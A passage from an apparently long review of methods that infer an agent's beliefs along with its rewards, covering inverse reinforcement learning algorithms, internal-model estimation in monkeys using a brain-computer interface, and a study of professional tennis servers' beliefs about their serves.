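The formulation can represent the agent's own beliefs separately, but the experiment did not use this feature. The researchers generated the traveller's policy from the true dynamics and constrained θ_B and θ_T to be equal in the algorithm. The experiment therefore tests whether the choices of an expert who understands the environment perfectly help to recover it.

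The researchers compared SERD with two methods that estimated the dynamics by counting transitions in the demonstrations. One was a discounted version of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The other was relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which compares the expert's runs with runs from another known policy, and the researchers had to simulate the latter. SERD gave a higher probability to new demonstrations from the true agent, and this advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.05) with more than 3 training demonstrations. Its estimates of the transitions and the policy were also closer to the truth.

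For the transfer task, Herman and colleagues took each method's estimated reward and dynamics to a second satellite image and computed a new policy there. SERD again predicted the true agent best, and the difference was significant with more than 12 demonstrations. They show the sizes of these gains only in graphs. They also don't compare the estimated reward weights directly with the true ones, so the evidence that SERD recovers the reward is indirect.

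*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) had already handled unknown dynamics without estimating them. Its first algorithm uses the recorded moves to work out how any set of reward weights translates into Q-values, then finds the weights that best explain the expert's actions. Its second fits the Q-values to the actions directly. In blackjack, the first algorithm found better policies than rival methods that were given the rules. In tic-tac-toe, both algorithms learned from a player who guarded against the best possible opponent, then did better than that player against an opponent who moved at random.

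Neither algorithm could reveal a false belief. The first assumes rational expectations, like other methods that work directly from recorded moves. The second recovers only Q-values, which mix the expert's wants and beliefs.

### More crossings, same uncertainty

The walker by the stream shows how SERD's assumption affects inferences about an agent with a false belief. As before, she believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, and the hut is worth 2 to her.

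If the observer has seen ten crossings and eight succeeded, they can estimate the true p to within about 25 percentage points. After 10,000 crossings, they can estimate it to within one point. The extra crossings don't help them infer the p she believes, because her choices still show only that pR = 1.

Assuming rational expectations gives p = 0.8 and R = 1.25. These values fit both the crossings and the choices, so more data of either kind will not reveal the mistake.

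If the observer already knows that the hut is worth 2, the two kinds of evidence conflict. The crossings point to 0.8 and the choices to 0.5. With one shared p, the SERD likelihood is highest at about 0.76, which is neither the true probability nor the believed one, and more data will not move it. Separate parameters would give the right answer for both. (A walker who learns from her own crossings will come to believe something close to 0.8, so the assumption is safer for agents with long experience of the same environment.)

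### Higher reward or rosier beliefs

Wei and colleagues allow the expert's internal model to differ from the true dynamics, so they must deal with the trade-off between reward and optimism. Suppose the expert takes an action more often than the current estimates predict. The observer then has to raise that action's Q-value. In the soft Bellman equation, the observer can do this by raising the action's reward or by moving some of the probability in B from a poor next state to a good one. If both changes raise the Q-value by the same amount, they also give the same V, and therefore the same choices by the expert in all earlier states.

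The earlier formula for r̂ made this exchange when the observer used T instead of the agent's model B. It also works with any other internal model in place of T, so every possible internal model fits the behaviour when paired with the right reward.

Wei and colleagues conclude that methods like SERD cannot in general recover the reward accurately. However, their proof allows a separate reward for every state-action pair, whereas Herman and colleagues allowed only two reward weights for the whole map. Suppose a traveller underestimates her chance of getting through any forest cell by 0.1. With almost no discounting, this looks like a penalty of about 1 where failure would reduce her reward by 10, and of about 0.2 where it would reduce her reward by 2. A single weight for disliking forests can't produce both penalties. Sharing parameters across many situations can therefore separate an agent's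 beliefs from its preferences, provided that both are the same in all those situations.

### A prior on accurate beliefs

Wei and colleagues instead assume that the expert's model is probably accurate. Their method maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

The policy π depends on the reward and on B. The parameter λ represents how accurate the observer assumes the expert's beliefs are. The second term lowers the score of any B that gives the recorded transitions low probability. Wei and colleagues treat this term as a prior, although it is computed from those transitions.

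Only the actions count when λ is 0, and the formula matches SERD's with a shared dynamics model when λ is 1. Wei and colleagues compare SERD to a λ near 0. This comparison fits the general formulation with separate parameters, but not the version Herman and colleagues ran.

In the walker's case, if the observer doesn't know what the hut is worth, any λ above 0 leads to p = 0.8 and R = 1.25. The alternatives explain her choices equally well, so even a tiny weight on the crossings is enough to select this pair. The prior amounts to an assumption that her beliefs are right and that the reward explains the rest of her behaviour. That assumption is sensible for a well-informed expert but wrong for this walker.

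If the observer knows that the hut is worth 2, the estimate of her belief depends on λ. It is 0.50 when λ is 0, 0.59 when λ is 0.1, 0.76 when λ is 1 and 0.80 when λ is 10. Reddy and colleagues avoid choosing such a weight by first learning the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of λ on a 5-by-5 grid where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the reward as the probability that each cell was the target, so the correct answer was 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. With λ at 0.001, the method gave the goal a probability of 0.21, and the goal and its two neighbours together 0.39. With λ at 0.5, these figures rose to 0.43 and 0.91, and raising λ to 10 barely changed them. For a two-stage method, which estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed, the corresponding figures were 0.36 and 0.39.

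The researchers also simulated runs in the estimated dynamics and looked for diagonal moves, which the real grid did not allow. Both the two-stage method and the method with a weak prior (λ at 0.001) produced many of them. In the two-stage method the false moves went in all directions, but with the weak prior they tended to point towards the goal. As the trade-off predicts, the dynamics estimated with the weak prior partly explained the expert's progress by including short cuts that did not exist.

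### Why the strong prior leads to caution

A high λ has another effect, which Wei and colleagues present as their main finding: the resulting policies cope well with situations that the data don't cover. To see why, start from the fact that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) at temperature 1. Substitute the soft Bellman equation for Q, discount each step, and add up over a long run. Most of the V terms cancel, and the average is

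(the expert's total reward) − (V at the start) + γ × (the total gap between Σ_s′ B V and Σ_s′ T V)

with the totals discounted and taken over the states and actions that the expert visits. A high λ forces B to be close to T there, so the last term is nearly 0. Maximising the likelihood then means making the expert's reward high and V at the start low.

V at the start is the value, including the entropy bonus, of the best plan under B. The prior stops the method from lowering this value by distorting the transitions in the data, but it puts no such limit on actions that the data don't contain. The method therefore tends to fit a B in which those actions lead to bad outcomes. Suppose a robot's recordings contain no backflips. If B implied that backflips always land and save a lot of time, it would be hard to explain why the expert never did them. A B in which backflips end badly makes the expert's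 behaviour more likely, and it also discourages the learner from trying them.

Earlier methods for learning from fixed recordings often add a hand-designed penalty for unfamiliar states. Wei and colleagues get a similar effect from the likelihood. However, the expert may have avoided backflips because she disliked them or because she never considered them, so the pessimistic part of B is weak evidence about what she believes.

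Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the learner's total reward and the expert's. The bound includes 1/(1 − γ) times the policy error and 1/(1 − γ)² times the square root of the dynamics error, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, these multipliers are 100 and 10,000. The large multiplier on the dynamics term is a good practical reason to require accurate dynamics, whatever the expert believed.

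### Good imitation on the robot benchmarks

The main test used three simulated bodies that have to run or hop, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. For each body, the researchers used 10 expert runs and one of three separate collections of transitions, which differed in how well they covered the expert's behaviour. They ran each of the nine resulting settings with five random seeds. They tested both the full method, which follows the gradient of the whole objective, and a simpler version, which uses an approximation that is valid when λ is high.

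The two versions beat the other methods in 6 of the 9 settings and came very close to the best in 2 more. The other methods included some that copy the expert without using the transition data and some that estimate the dynamics first. The two versions clearly lost only on HalfCheetah with transition data that covered little of the expert's behaviour, where Wei and colleagues think their method was too cautious. The full version did better than the simpler one in 7 settings, but its training was less stable.

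These scores measure how much of the true reward the learned policy collects, so they are evidence of good imitation but little evidence that the method recovered the expert's internal dynamics model. Wei and colleagues set the weights to favour accurate dynamics, and a method that replaced the expert's beliefs with the truth could score just as well. The expert runs came from policies trained with soft actor-critic, which learns action values without building a model of the dynamics, so these experts had no explicit internal model to recover. The researchers leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

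*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how inaccurate the inferred reward is when the observer wrongly assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate. In simulated environments, moves sometimes went in an unintended direction, and the demonstrators underestimated how often this happened. The error in the inferred reward was strongly correlated with how much the false belief changed the demonstrator's policy, and small changes in the policy led to small errors. These results are more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, though they come from a few simulated tasks. They also suggest that the size of a false belief matters less than its effect on what the agent does.

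### Learning false beliefs from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to recover mistaken beliefs. Their observer knows how a robot works and asks a person to rate examples of its behaviour. The method assumes that people give high ratings when the robot does what they would expect of a good robot, given their own wants and beliefs about what its actions do. The predicted rating is the maximum rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person's softmax policy gives to the robot's actions. If a run has two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 60% of the maximum.

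In one simulation on a 7-by-7 grid, the rater believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Gong and Zhang's method had an error of 12.17 in the estimated reward and 0.06 in the estimated beliefs. When the same method assumed that the rater understood the robot, the errors were 26.72 and 0.56. A variant of SERD adapted to ratings had errors of 16.43 and 0.38. Methods that ignored the false belief inferred roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted.

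The simulated raters followed the method's own rating formula, so its assumptions held by construction. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the data don't identify the reward and beliefs uniquely, and that learning the beliefs along with the reward makes this problem worse. Their method relies on prior distributions to choose among the possible answers.

They also ran a small study in which people rated a robot that fetches coffee and may use an umbrella when it rains. Half saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one, and 12 people in each group gave usable answers. Before rating the robot, participants estimated how likely it was to spill coffee while holding an umbrella. The humanoid group expected more spills (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047), although the researchers had programmed the humanoid to spill less. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting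 wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

The method inferred both differences in the right direction from the ratings alone. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the preference difference in the wrong direction. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the researchers measured the beliefs separately from the behaviour. But the check tests only the direction of two differences between small groups, and random guesses would get both right one time in four.

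The robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they believed, which makes it hard to tell how much the beliefs alone affected the ratings. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) addresses this with a randomised trial of 211 people. The participants planned routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. The participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn by watching how slippery the ground really was.

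People who rated the edges as more dangerous gave feedback that favoured longer, safer routes, whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or placed obstacles to stop the elf. The instructions changed the feedback partly by changing these danger ratings, with an indirect effect of 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on maps that looked icy (0.15 to 0.55). An observer who assumed that everyone knew the true dynamics would have mistaken this shift for a difference in preferences.

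The instructions also had a direct effect, not explained by the danger ratings, of 0.48 on the grassy maps and 0.66 on the icy ones. This may be because some participants did what they thought the researchers wanted, or because a single question about slipping measured their beliefs poorly. Shaheen and colleagues cite Herman and colleagues' method and Gong and Zhang's method as learning the reward and the dynamics together, but did not run either on their own data. A successful method should find that the two groups in those data have different beliefs but the same reward.

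## Monkeys controlling a cursor through a brain–computer interface

Gong and Zhang had to infer both what their raters wanted and what they believed. Inferring beliefs is easier if the observer already knows the environment exactly and has good reason to think they know the goal. Experiments with brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into movements of a device, nearly meet these conditions. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, used such an experiment to estimate a monkey's internal dynamics model. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, further developed the method, which they call internal model estimation, and applied it to two monkeys.

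### A cursor with known dynamics

Each monkey had a 96-channel electrode array in the part of its motor cortex that controls the arm. In a typical session the array picked up 26 units in monkey A and 39 in monkey C, where a unit is one neuron or a few that the researchers couldn't tell apart. A computer counted each unit's spikes (electrical pulses) every 33 milliseconds and moved a cursor on a screen according to two equations:

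pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + Δvₜ₋₁

vₜ = Wūₜ + w

Here p is the cursor's position, v is its velocity and Δ is the 33-millisecond time step. The list ū contains each unit's average spike count over the last five steps. Each column of W corresponds to one unit and gives the direction and strength of its effect on the cursor, and w is a constant offset.

The researchers set W and w at the start of each day from about 40 calibration trials, by relating the spikes to the direction of the target. The monkey then had two seconds to move the cursor from the centre to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle, and got a sip of water if it succeeded. The targets were 85 mm from the centre for monkey A and about 72 mm for monkey C. Both monkeys succeeded nearly every time and took less than a second on average, so the errors in this study are mostly wobbles and detours on the way to the target.

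An arm would be much harder to study than the cursor. Thousands of neurons drive an arm, and researchers can record only a few of them, as Golub, Chase and colleagues (2016) point out in *Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control*. Arms also have complicated physics, and an animal feels its arm as well as seeing it. With the interface, researchers record every unit that drives the cursor, the monkey can follow the cursor only by sight, and researchers can change W whenever they like.

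### Aiming from a predicted position

The monkey sees the cursor's movements after a delay. When a target appeared, the recorded activity began to respond after 100 milliseconds in monkey A and 133 milliseconds in monkey C. In a 2012 experiment with one monkey, reported in *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control*, Golub, Yu and Chase measured the delay differently. They hid the cursor until it had left a zone around the centre, and found that the monkey began to correct the cursor's course about 130 milliseconds, or four time steps, after it became visible.

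The researchers also tested which cursor position the monkey was aiming from. Across 9,750 trials, the monkey's commands pointed closer to the target when the researchers drew them from the cursor's present position than from its position four steps earlier. The monkey had not yet seen the cursor in its present position, so it had presumably predicted where the cursor would be. The 2015 study found the same pattern in both animals.

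Internal model estimation builds this prediction in. At time t, the monkey has seen the cursor's position and velocity as they were τ steps ago. It starts from there and works forwards to the present, using its own recent commands:

p̂ₖ = p̂ₖ₋₁ + Δv̂ₖ₋₁

v̂ₖ = Av̂ₖ₋₁ + Ŵuₖ + ŵ + noise

The hats mark what the monkey believes, and u is the spike count in a single step. Ŵ holds the pushes the monkey expects from each unit, and A describes how much of the cursor's velocity it expects to carry over from one step to the next. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and everything else is linear, so the true mapping is one of the models the method could find. The predicted position is a simple belief state because it is the monkey's estimate of something it can't see yet.

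The last equation gives the goal. If G is the target's position, then

G = p̂ₜ + αₜv̂ₜ + noise

where αₜ is any number from 0 upwards. In words, the monkey tries to send the cursor straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. The free number αₜ means that the method makes no assumption about how fast the monkey wants to go. There is no reward function to estimate and no softmax choice, because straight aiming takes the place of both the reward and the planner.

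### A command that misses

Ignoring the smoothing, suppose each extra spike from either of two units, X and Y, pushes the cursor 1 mm per step. X pushes it right and Y pushes it up, but the monkey believes that both push it right. The target is 85 mm to the right of the centre, and the monkey last saw the cursor at rest in the centre. In each of the two steps since then, it has sent 3 extra spikes from X and 2 from Y, and now it sends the same command again.

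| | Under the monkey's model | Under the true mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Position after two commands | 10 mm right | 6 mm right, 4 mm up |
| Movement from the third command | 5 mm right | 3 mm right, 2 mm up |
| Angle between movement and target centre | 0° | about 37° |

The monkey had to make the cursor overlap the target, so the study counts only the part of the angle by which the cursor would miss altogether. With a cursor and target each 7 mm in radius, that part is about 26° here.

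If the monkey had sent 5 extra spikes from X and none from Y, the cursor would have gone straight to the target under both mappings. A fixed false belief can therefore produce a direct path on one trial and a detour on the next, depending on which units fire the extra spikes. In the real data, the cursor went fairly straight on most trials and took a roundabout path on a smaller number. The fitted model's predictions pointed at the target on both kinds of trial.

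### Fitting the model and testing it on new trials

The observer knows the spikes, the cursor's path and the target, but not the monkey's predictions. Golub and colleagues estimate the predictions and the model together using expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step finds the predicted positions and velocities that would best reconcile the current estimate of the model with straight aiming. The second adjusts the model to fit those predictions. They usually repeated the two steps 5,000 times. In the 2013 version they also estimated the delay, whereas in the 2015 study they fixed it at the measured values.

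With 26 units, the monkey's model has 58 numbers in A, Ŵ and ŵ. But the same 58 numbers have to fit the activity at thousands of time steps on the way to 16 different targets, whereas the walker by the stream faced the same choice every time.

To test a model, the researchers held back one trial to each target, fitted the model to the remaining trials from that session, and repeated this until they had tested every trial. On a held-back trial, the model received the last cursor position and velocity that the monkey could have seen, plus the recorded spikes. It did not receive the target.

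The study covers 5,908 trials from 36 sessions with monkey A and 4,577 trials from 18 sessions with monkey C. When the researchers used the fitted models instead of the true mapping to convert spikes into cursor movements, the average error fell by 70% for monkey A and 59% for monkey C. They summarize this result by saying that a mismatch between the monkey's internal model and the interface explains about 65% of cursor errors.

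Some of that improvement comes from smoothing the velocities and using what the monkey had seen of the cursor's motion. A version that did neither and relied only on Ŵ and ŵ still removed 54% and 46% of the error in the unsmoothed commands. So if Ŵ represents beliefs, most of the effect comes from different beliefs about which way each unit pushes.

The researchers then gave the method the cursor's velocity instead of the spikes, and the fitted models no longer accounted for the errors. The models also failed to account for them when the researchers shuffled only the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor, leaving its movements unchanged. An observer who saw only the cursor's behaviour therefore could not have recovered these models, because many patterns of spikes can produce the same velocity, and the monkey's internal model may treat those patterns differently.

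According to the fitted models, the monkeys also meant to hold the cursor steadier before the target appeared, and to move it faster afterwards, than they did. The models were fitted only to data from the start of cursor movement onwards, so the result for the holding period extends to a part of the task not used for fitting. People have long had trouble stopping and speeding up cursors of this kind, and Golub and colleagues suggest that a mismatched internal model may be the reason.

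### Changing the mapping

With monkey A, the researchers also changed the true dynamics partway through each session and tracked the estimated model. They rotated the directions in which units pushed the cursor, by 90° for a quarter of the units in 5 sessions, by 60° for half of them in 20 sessions, and by 30° for all of them in 11 sessions. In 33 of the 36 sessions, they later restored the original mapping.

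The researchers refitted the monkey's model throughout the session, each time using the previous 48 trials. The model was stable before the mapping changed, moved gradually towards the new mapping afterwards, and moved back once the old mapping returned. It never fully matched either mapping, even late in each block.

The 2012 paper had already looked at 20 sessions in which the directions in which half of the units pushed the cursor were rotated by 60° partway through. Instead of fitting an internal model, it assumed that about 160 trials of practice had taught the monkey the original mapping. For the first 48 trials after the switch, the monkey's activity still suited the old mapping better than the new one, but after 80 trials it suited the new one better. In the first trial after one switch, the cursor went off course, but the monkey's commands would have sent it to the target under the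 old mapping.

The walker's case called for this kind of test, in which the environment changes and the agent's behaviour could show what it expected. The result clearly shows that the monkey was slow to adjust to the new mapping, but the monkey could have behaved this way without a model that predicts where the cursor will go. A monkey that had only learned which neural activity to produce for each target direction would also carry on as before and then gradually change. The 2015 study allows for a related possibility, an inverse model, which goes directly from a desired movement to a command.

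### A belief or a better decoder?

The reviewers of the 2015 study raised a similar difficulty, asking why the fitted model wasn't simply the mapping that the calibration should have found. Golub and colleagues agreed that driving the cursor with the fitted model might improve control, and left testing this to future experiments.

I think this is the main weakness in the evidence, and it comes from the way the method defines the goal.

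The method looks for the mapping under which the monkey's neural activity points toward the targets. Any mapping that reads the intended direction well from noisy activity will do well on that test, including on new trials, whether or not it matches the monkey's internal model. The original W came from about 40 calibration trials, while each fitted model could use around 150 trials of actual cursor control in monkey A's sessions.

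The reviewers suggested that a monkey with perfectly accurate beliefs and noisy neurons might appear to have a false model. Neurons often vary together, and one can choose a mapping that mostly cancels their shared noise. In response, the researchers simulated such a monkey, using noise from the real recordings. The simulated commands had larger errors under the fitted models than under the true mapping, the opposite of the real result.

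That counts against the noise explanation but doesn't rule it out. To separate intention from noise, the simulation assumed that the monkey wanted to move the cursor in the direction each recorded pattern would have moved it. Noise that turned the cursor away from the target would therefore have counted as intention, and the noise explanation depends on this kind of noise.

The reviewers also suggested that the monkeys might know the mapping but be unable to produce the right activity. For example, if they could only produce patterns that moved the cursor up, down, left or right, they would have to zigzag towards a diagonal target. Golub and colleagues found that the gaps between the directions the monkeys produced were typically under a quarter of a degree. So the monkeys could move the cursor in every direction, though not necessarily with equal ease or at the speed they wanted.

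Other work suggests that such limits are real. The 2016 review by Golub and colleagues describes evidence that tasks can be hard to learn if they require new patterns of activity across the neural population. Galgali and Mante, in *Set in one's thoughts*, discuss a later experiment by Golub's group in which learning changed some aspects of motor cortex activity but not others. Because these findings concern learning, they apply most directly to the sessions with a changed mapping, where a remaining mismatch could reflect the monkey's difficulty in producing the required activity as well as its incomplete knowledge of the new mapping.

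### Straight aiming, linearity and the delay

This method assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target, where other methods assume a known reward. In either case, a wrong assumption would lead the method to attribute a false belief to the agent. Suppose a monkey understood the interface perfectly but always aimed 10° to the left of the target. The method would conclude that the monkey aimed straight and believed the cursor went 10° further to the right than it does. The monkeys had no such constant bias, since their errors to the left and right roughly cancelled out before the mapping changed. But the method could still mistake more complicated habits, such as taking a curved path to some targets, for beliefs and include them in Ŵ.

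The 2025 review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise as the usual assumption in models of movement control. Linearity is a safer assumption here than it would be for an arm, because the true mapping is linear. If the monkey's beliefs about the mapping are nonlinear, the method finds a linear approximation to them. Later methods for estimating people's beliefs can handle nonlinear dynamics.

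The delay matters because an agent acting on old information can look like one with false beliefs. If the cursor has drifted upwards in the last 100 milliseconds and the monkey hasn't seen this yet, its next command will look wrong to an observer who assumes it has. The effect is small in this experiment. In the worked example, the monkey's predicted position was 4 mm too low, but the target was about 80 mm away, so this changed the direction to the target by only 3°, and most of the error came from the command.

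For the same reason, the data are weak evidence about how the monkey makes its predictions. Golub and colleagues also fitted models in which the monkey aimed from the last position it had seen, or predicted the present position without using its recent commands. All of these had similar errors on new trials. They rejected the simplest version because the monkey's commands pointed closest to the target from positions more recent than the last one it could have seen. They chose the full version partly because it agreed with earlier research on how brains use copies of their own commands.

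*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) objects to this line of research, arguing that scientists adjust internal models to fit whatever the data show. The held-back trials partly answer this objection, since a model fitted to noise would have failed on them. Hiding the cursor for longer in the middle of a movement would give a stronger answer. The cursor positions predicted by the fitted model and the true mapping would then grow further apart, and the monkey's commands would show which of the two it was aiming from.

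## What professional tennis servers believe about their serves

Golub and colleagues had to assume that their monkeys aimed straight at the target, but in professional sport the observer knows the goal from the rules. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) use this to infer what some of the world's best players believe about their own serves. They reverse the usual form of dynamic discrete choice by assuming the reward and inferring the beliefs.

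### A service game as a decision process

One player serves throughout a game of tennis. The first player to win at least four points with a lead of at least two wins the game. A serve that misses the marked box is a fault. After a first fault, the server gets a second serve, and loses the point if that also misses.

The state is the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. Anderson and colleagues include these directions because repeating a serve might make it more accurate or easier to return, which they call muscle memory. The action is to serve to the receiver's left, to his right or into his body. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

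The server's internal dynamics model consists of two probabilities for each direction in each state: the chance that the serve lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. On a first serve, the value of direction d is

W(d) = in(d) × [win(d) × W⁺ + (1 − win(d)) × W⁻] + (1 − in(d)) × W₂

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the chances of winning the game after winning or losing this point, and W₂ is the chance of winning it with a second serve to come. On a second serve, W⁻ takes the place of W₂.

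The server then chooses using the softmax formula. Anderson and colleagues try three planners. A full-game planner uses the equation unchanged. A point-by-point planner counts only the current point, so W⁺ is 1 and W⁻ is 0. A serve-by-serve planner also leaves out the second serve, so W₂ is 0.

### What a known reward settles

The model has 298 possible states. In each state, the server's choice frequencies provide two free numbers and his beliefs consist of six probabilities, for totals of 596 and 1,788. As in the earlier count, knowing the reward is not enough to identify the beliefs, so Anderson and colleagues reduce them to 32 parameters by assuming that they depend only on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the last first serve to that side. The temperature is the 33rd unknown. According to Rawat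 and Rust, the known reward and these restrictions make it possible to identify the servers' beliefs.

The estimates of the server's beliefs also depend heavily on the recorded results of his serves. As with the walker by the stream, choices determine beliefs only relative to the temperature. They show which directions the server prefers, but very little about how good he thinks his serve is overall. Anderson and colleagues fill this gap by using the same 32 parameters to explain the server's choices and to predict where his serves land and who wins the rally. Herman and colleagues shared parameters in the same way in their satellite-image experiment.

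Suppose a server wins 48% of points when he hits his second serve to the left and 38% when he hits it into the body, but chooses the body 70% of the time. Under the softmax formula, he must value the body serve more by 0.85 times the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, he must believe it is better by 8.5 percentage points, which is far from the recorded results. At a temperature of 0.001, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The best joint fit therefore has a temperature near zero and a belief that both serves win about 41% of the time, which is his average over all second serves to these two locations.

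But he might believe that both serves win 48% of the time, or that both win 38%. His choices are evidence that he underrates the left serve relative to the body serve, but the 41% figure comes from the results. The real players' fitted temperatures were also small, and their fitted beliefs put the three directions closer to equal than they were.

### Rational expectations and the alternative

Structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, usually assumes rational expectations, so the observer can use the true dynamics as the agent's beliefs. The assumption is plausible for people with long practice and a lot at stake. It also gives economists a simple way to forecast behaviour after a policy change, by assuming that people will learn the new probabilities.

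If we assume that the server in the example has rational expectations and only wants to win, no temperature can explain his choices, because softmax choice never favours the worse of two options. If we let the reward vary instead, we conclude that he likes body serves enough to give up at least ten percentage points of his chance of winning the point. This is hard to believe of a professional. It also leads to a different forecast, because showing him the statistics should change his serve if he is mistaken but not if he enjoys serving at the body.

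An observer who drops the assumption of rational expectations can detect such mistakes, but only if the reward is known from another source. A commuter's choice of route, for example, has no official score. Forecasting also becomes harder, because it requires a theory of how false beliefs change.

### Ten pairings and three steps

The data come from the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced record of professional matches. The main analysis covers ten pairings of server and receiver among six former world number ones (Federer, Nadal, Djokovic, Murray, Sampras and Agassi) on hard courts, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves for each pairing. Anderson and colleagues analyse each pairing separately, in three steps:

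1. They estimate how often the server chooses each direction, and separately how often each direction lands in and wins the rally. These success rates stand in for the true dynamics.
2. For each planner, they find the beliefs and temperature that best fit the choices and the results together.
3. They calculate the best strategy under the success rates from step 1 and compare it with the server's actual play.

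Anderson and colleagues also test a prediction from game theory. If both players are in equilibrium and the server mixes directions, every direction he uses must give him the same chance of winning the point. Otherwise, he could gain by using the better one more often. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found no significant difference in the chance of winning between left and right first serves, and later work with nearly 500,000 serves had the same result. Anderson and colleagues, however, reject equal chances in nine of the ten pairings.

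That result depends heavily on accounting for muscle memory. When Anderson and colleagues leave it out, they reject equality in only two pairings. Yet the directions of recent serves had a statistically significant effect on success rates in only two pairings, although they clearly affected which way most players served. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers may cancel the effect on success rates by adjusting their position.

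### How much the servers lose

This table shows the results for five of the pairings. The middle columns give the win rates that follow from the fitted beliefs, and the last column gives the win rate of the best strategy under the estimated true probabilities.

| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Under fitted beliefs, point-by-point planner | Under fitted beliefs, full-game planner | Best strategy |
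|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.0% | 81.8% | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% | 93.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 86.9% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 86.6% | 75.7% | 94.9% |

Across all ten pairings, the best strategy would add 6 to 20 percentage points to the model's estimate of the server's current win rate, or about 10 on average. For every pairing, Anderson and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the server is already playing the best strategy. They also reject it for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface in a wider sample that includes women. The gains are large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. If a player's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, the chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%.

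Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the loss to false beliefs rather than poor planning. A server with accurate beliefs who planned one point at a time would come within about one percentage point of the best full-game strategy, so planning further ahead would hardly help.

How inaccurate servers' beliefs look depends on how far ahead they are assumed to plan. If they plan over the full game, they appear pessimistic, with beliefs that imply win rates 3 to 16 percentage points below their real ones. If they plan point by point, they appear to be roughly right about their overall chances and wrong mainly about which direction is better. By Anderson and colleagues' count, the point-by-point model did best in four pairings, the serve-by-serve model in three and the full-game model in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description of the choices did better than any planning model.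 The point-by-point and serve-by-serve models often can't be distinguished using the data. In four pairings, their log-likelihoods differ by 1 or less over more than a thousand serves.

The estimated gains are probably too high. The best strategy picks whichever direction has the highest estimated value in each state, and some of those estimates will be high by luck, most likely those for directions the server rarely uses. For example, only about 37 of Nadal's 707 recorded second serves to Djokovic went to the right. A win rate of 91.6% would also make Nadal's serve more effective against Djokovic than Sampras's was against Agassi, which seems a lot to gain from changing direction alone.

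Anderson and colleagues checked for this problem by testing the best strategy against 500 random sets of success rates, and it still beat the server's actual play. But they centred these sets on the original estimates, so a serve direction that had looked good by luck would still look good in most of them. Choosing the strategy from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be a stricter check.

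### Other explanations for the same serves

A reviewer objected that servers might know things that aren't in the data, such as their own health and stamina, which could change their chances. Anderson and colleagues reply that the success rates they used are averages over such conditions, and that a strategy that ignores the server's private knowledge still wins more often on average. They also found no significant change in the success rates between groups of years or between first and later sets. This makes fatigue a less likely explanation, although a server could still be saving energy without his success rates changing.

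However, their first reply assumes that a direction would keep its recorded success rate if the server used it all the time. Suppose the receiver stands too far to his right half the time, and a left serve wins 60% of points when he does and 30% when he doesn't, while a body serve always wins 45%. A server who watches the receiver will serve left in the first case and into the body in the second. He will win 52.5% of points, compared with 45% if he always served left. But the data will show left serves winning 60% and body serves 45%, so always serving left will look like an improvement. The Match Charting Project doesn't record the receiver's position or the speed and spin of the serve, so this could be happening in the real data.

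Risk aversion is less of a concern because a game has only two outcomes, so cautious and reckless servers should both maximise their chance of winning. But a server who hated double faults for their own sake would choose safer second serves, and an observer using this method would conclude that he overrated those serves.

Concealment is harder to dismiss. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) describes how professionals train to use the same motion for every serve, so that receivers can't read the direction. But a receiver can still notice that more serves are going left, and will then start to cover that side. The server may know that his left serve currently wins more often but would stop doing so if he used it more. The method would treat this accurate belief as an underestimate of the left serve.

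Anderson and colleagues argue that a receiver could not detect a brief change of strategy. They accept that he would adapt to a lasting one, and they don't advise players to adopt the best strategy they calculate. They also calculate mixed strategies that would be harder to detect and still beat the servers' actual play. They think the ultimate test would be a field experiment in which players try the recommended serves.

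A server might also hold back his best serve for a crucial point in a later game, which the model can't represent because its reward covers only the current game. Most of the servers changed how often they served in each direction over the years, so a single fixed set of beliefs is at best an average of what they believed at different times.

### Asking people what they believe

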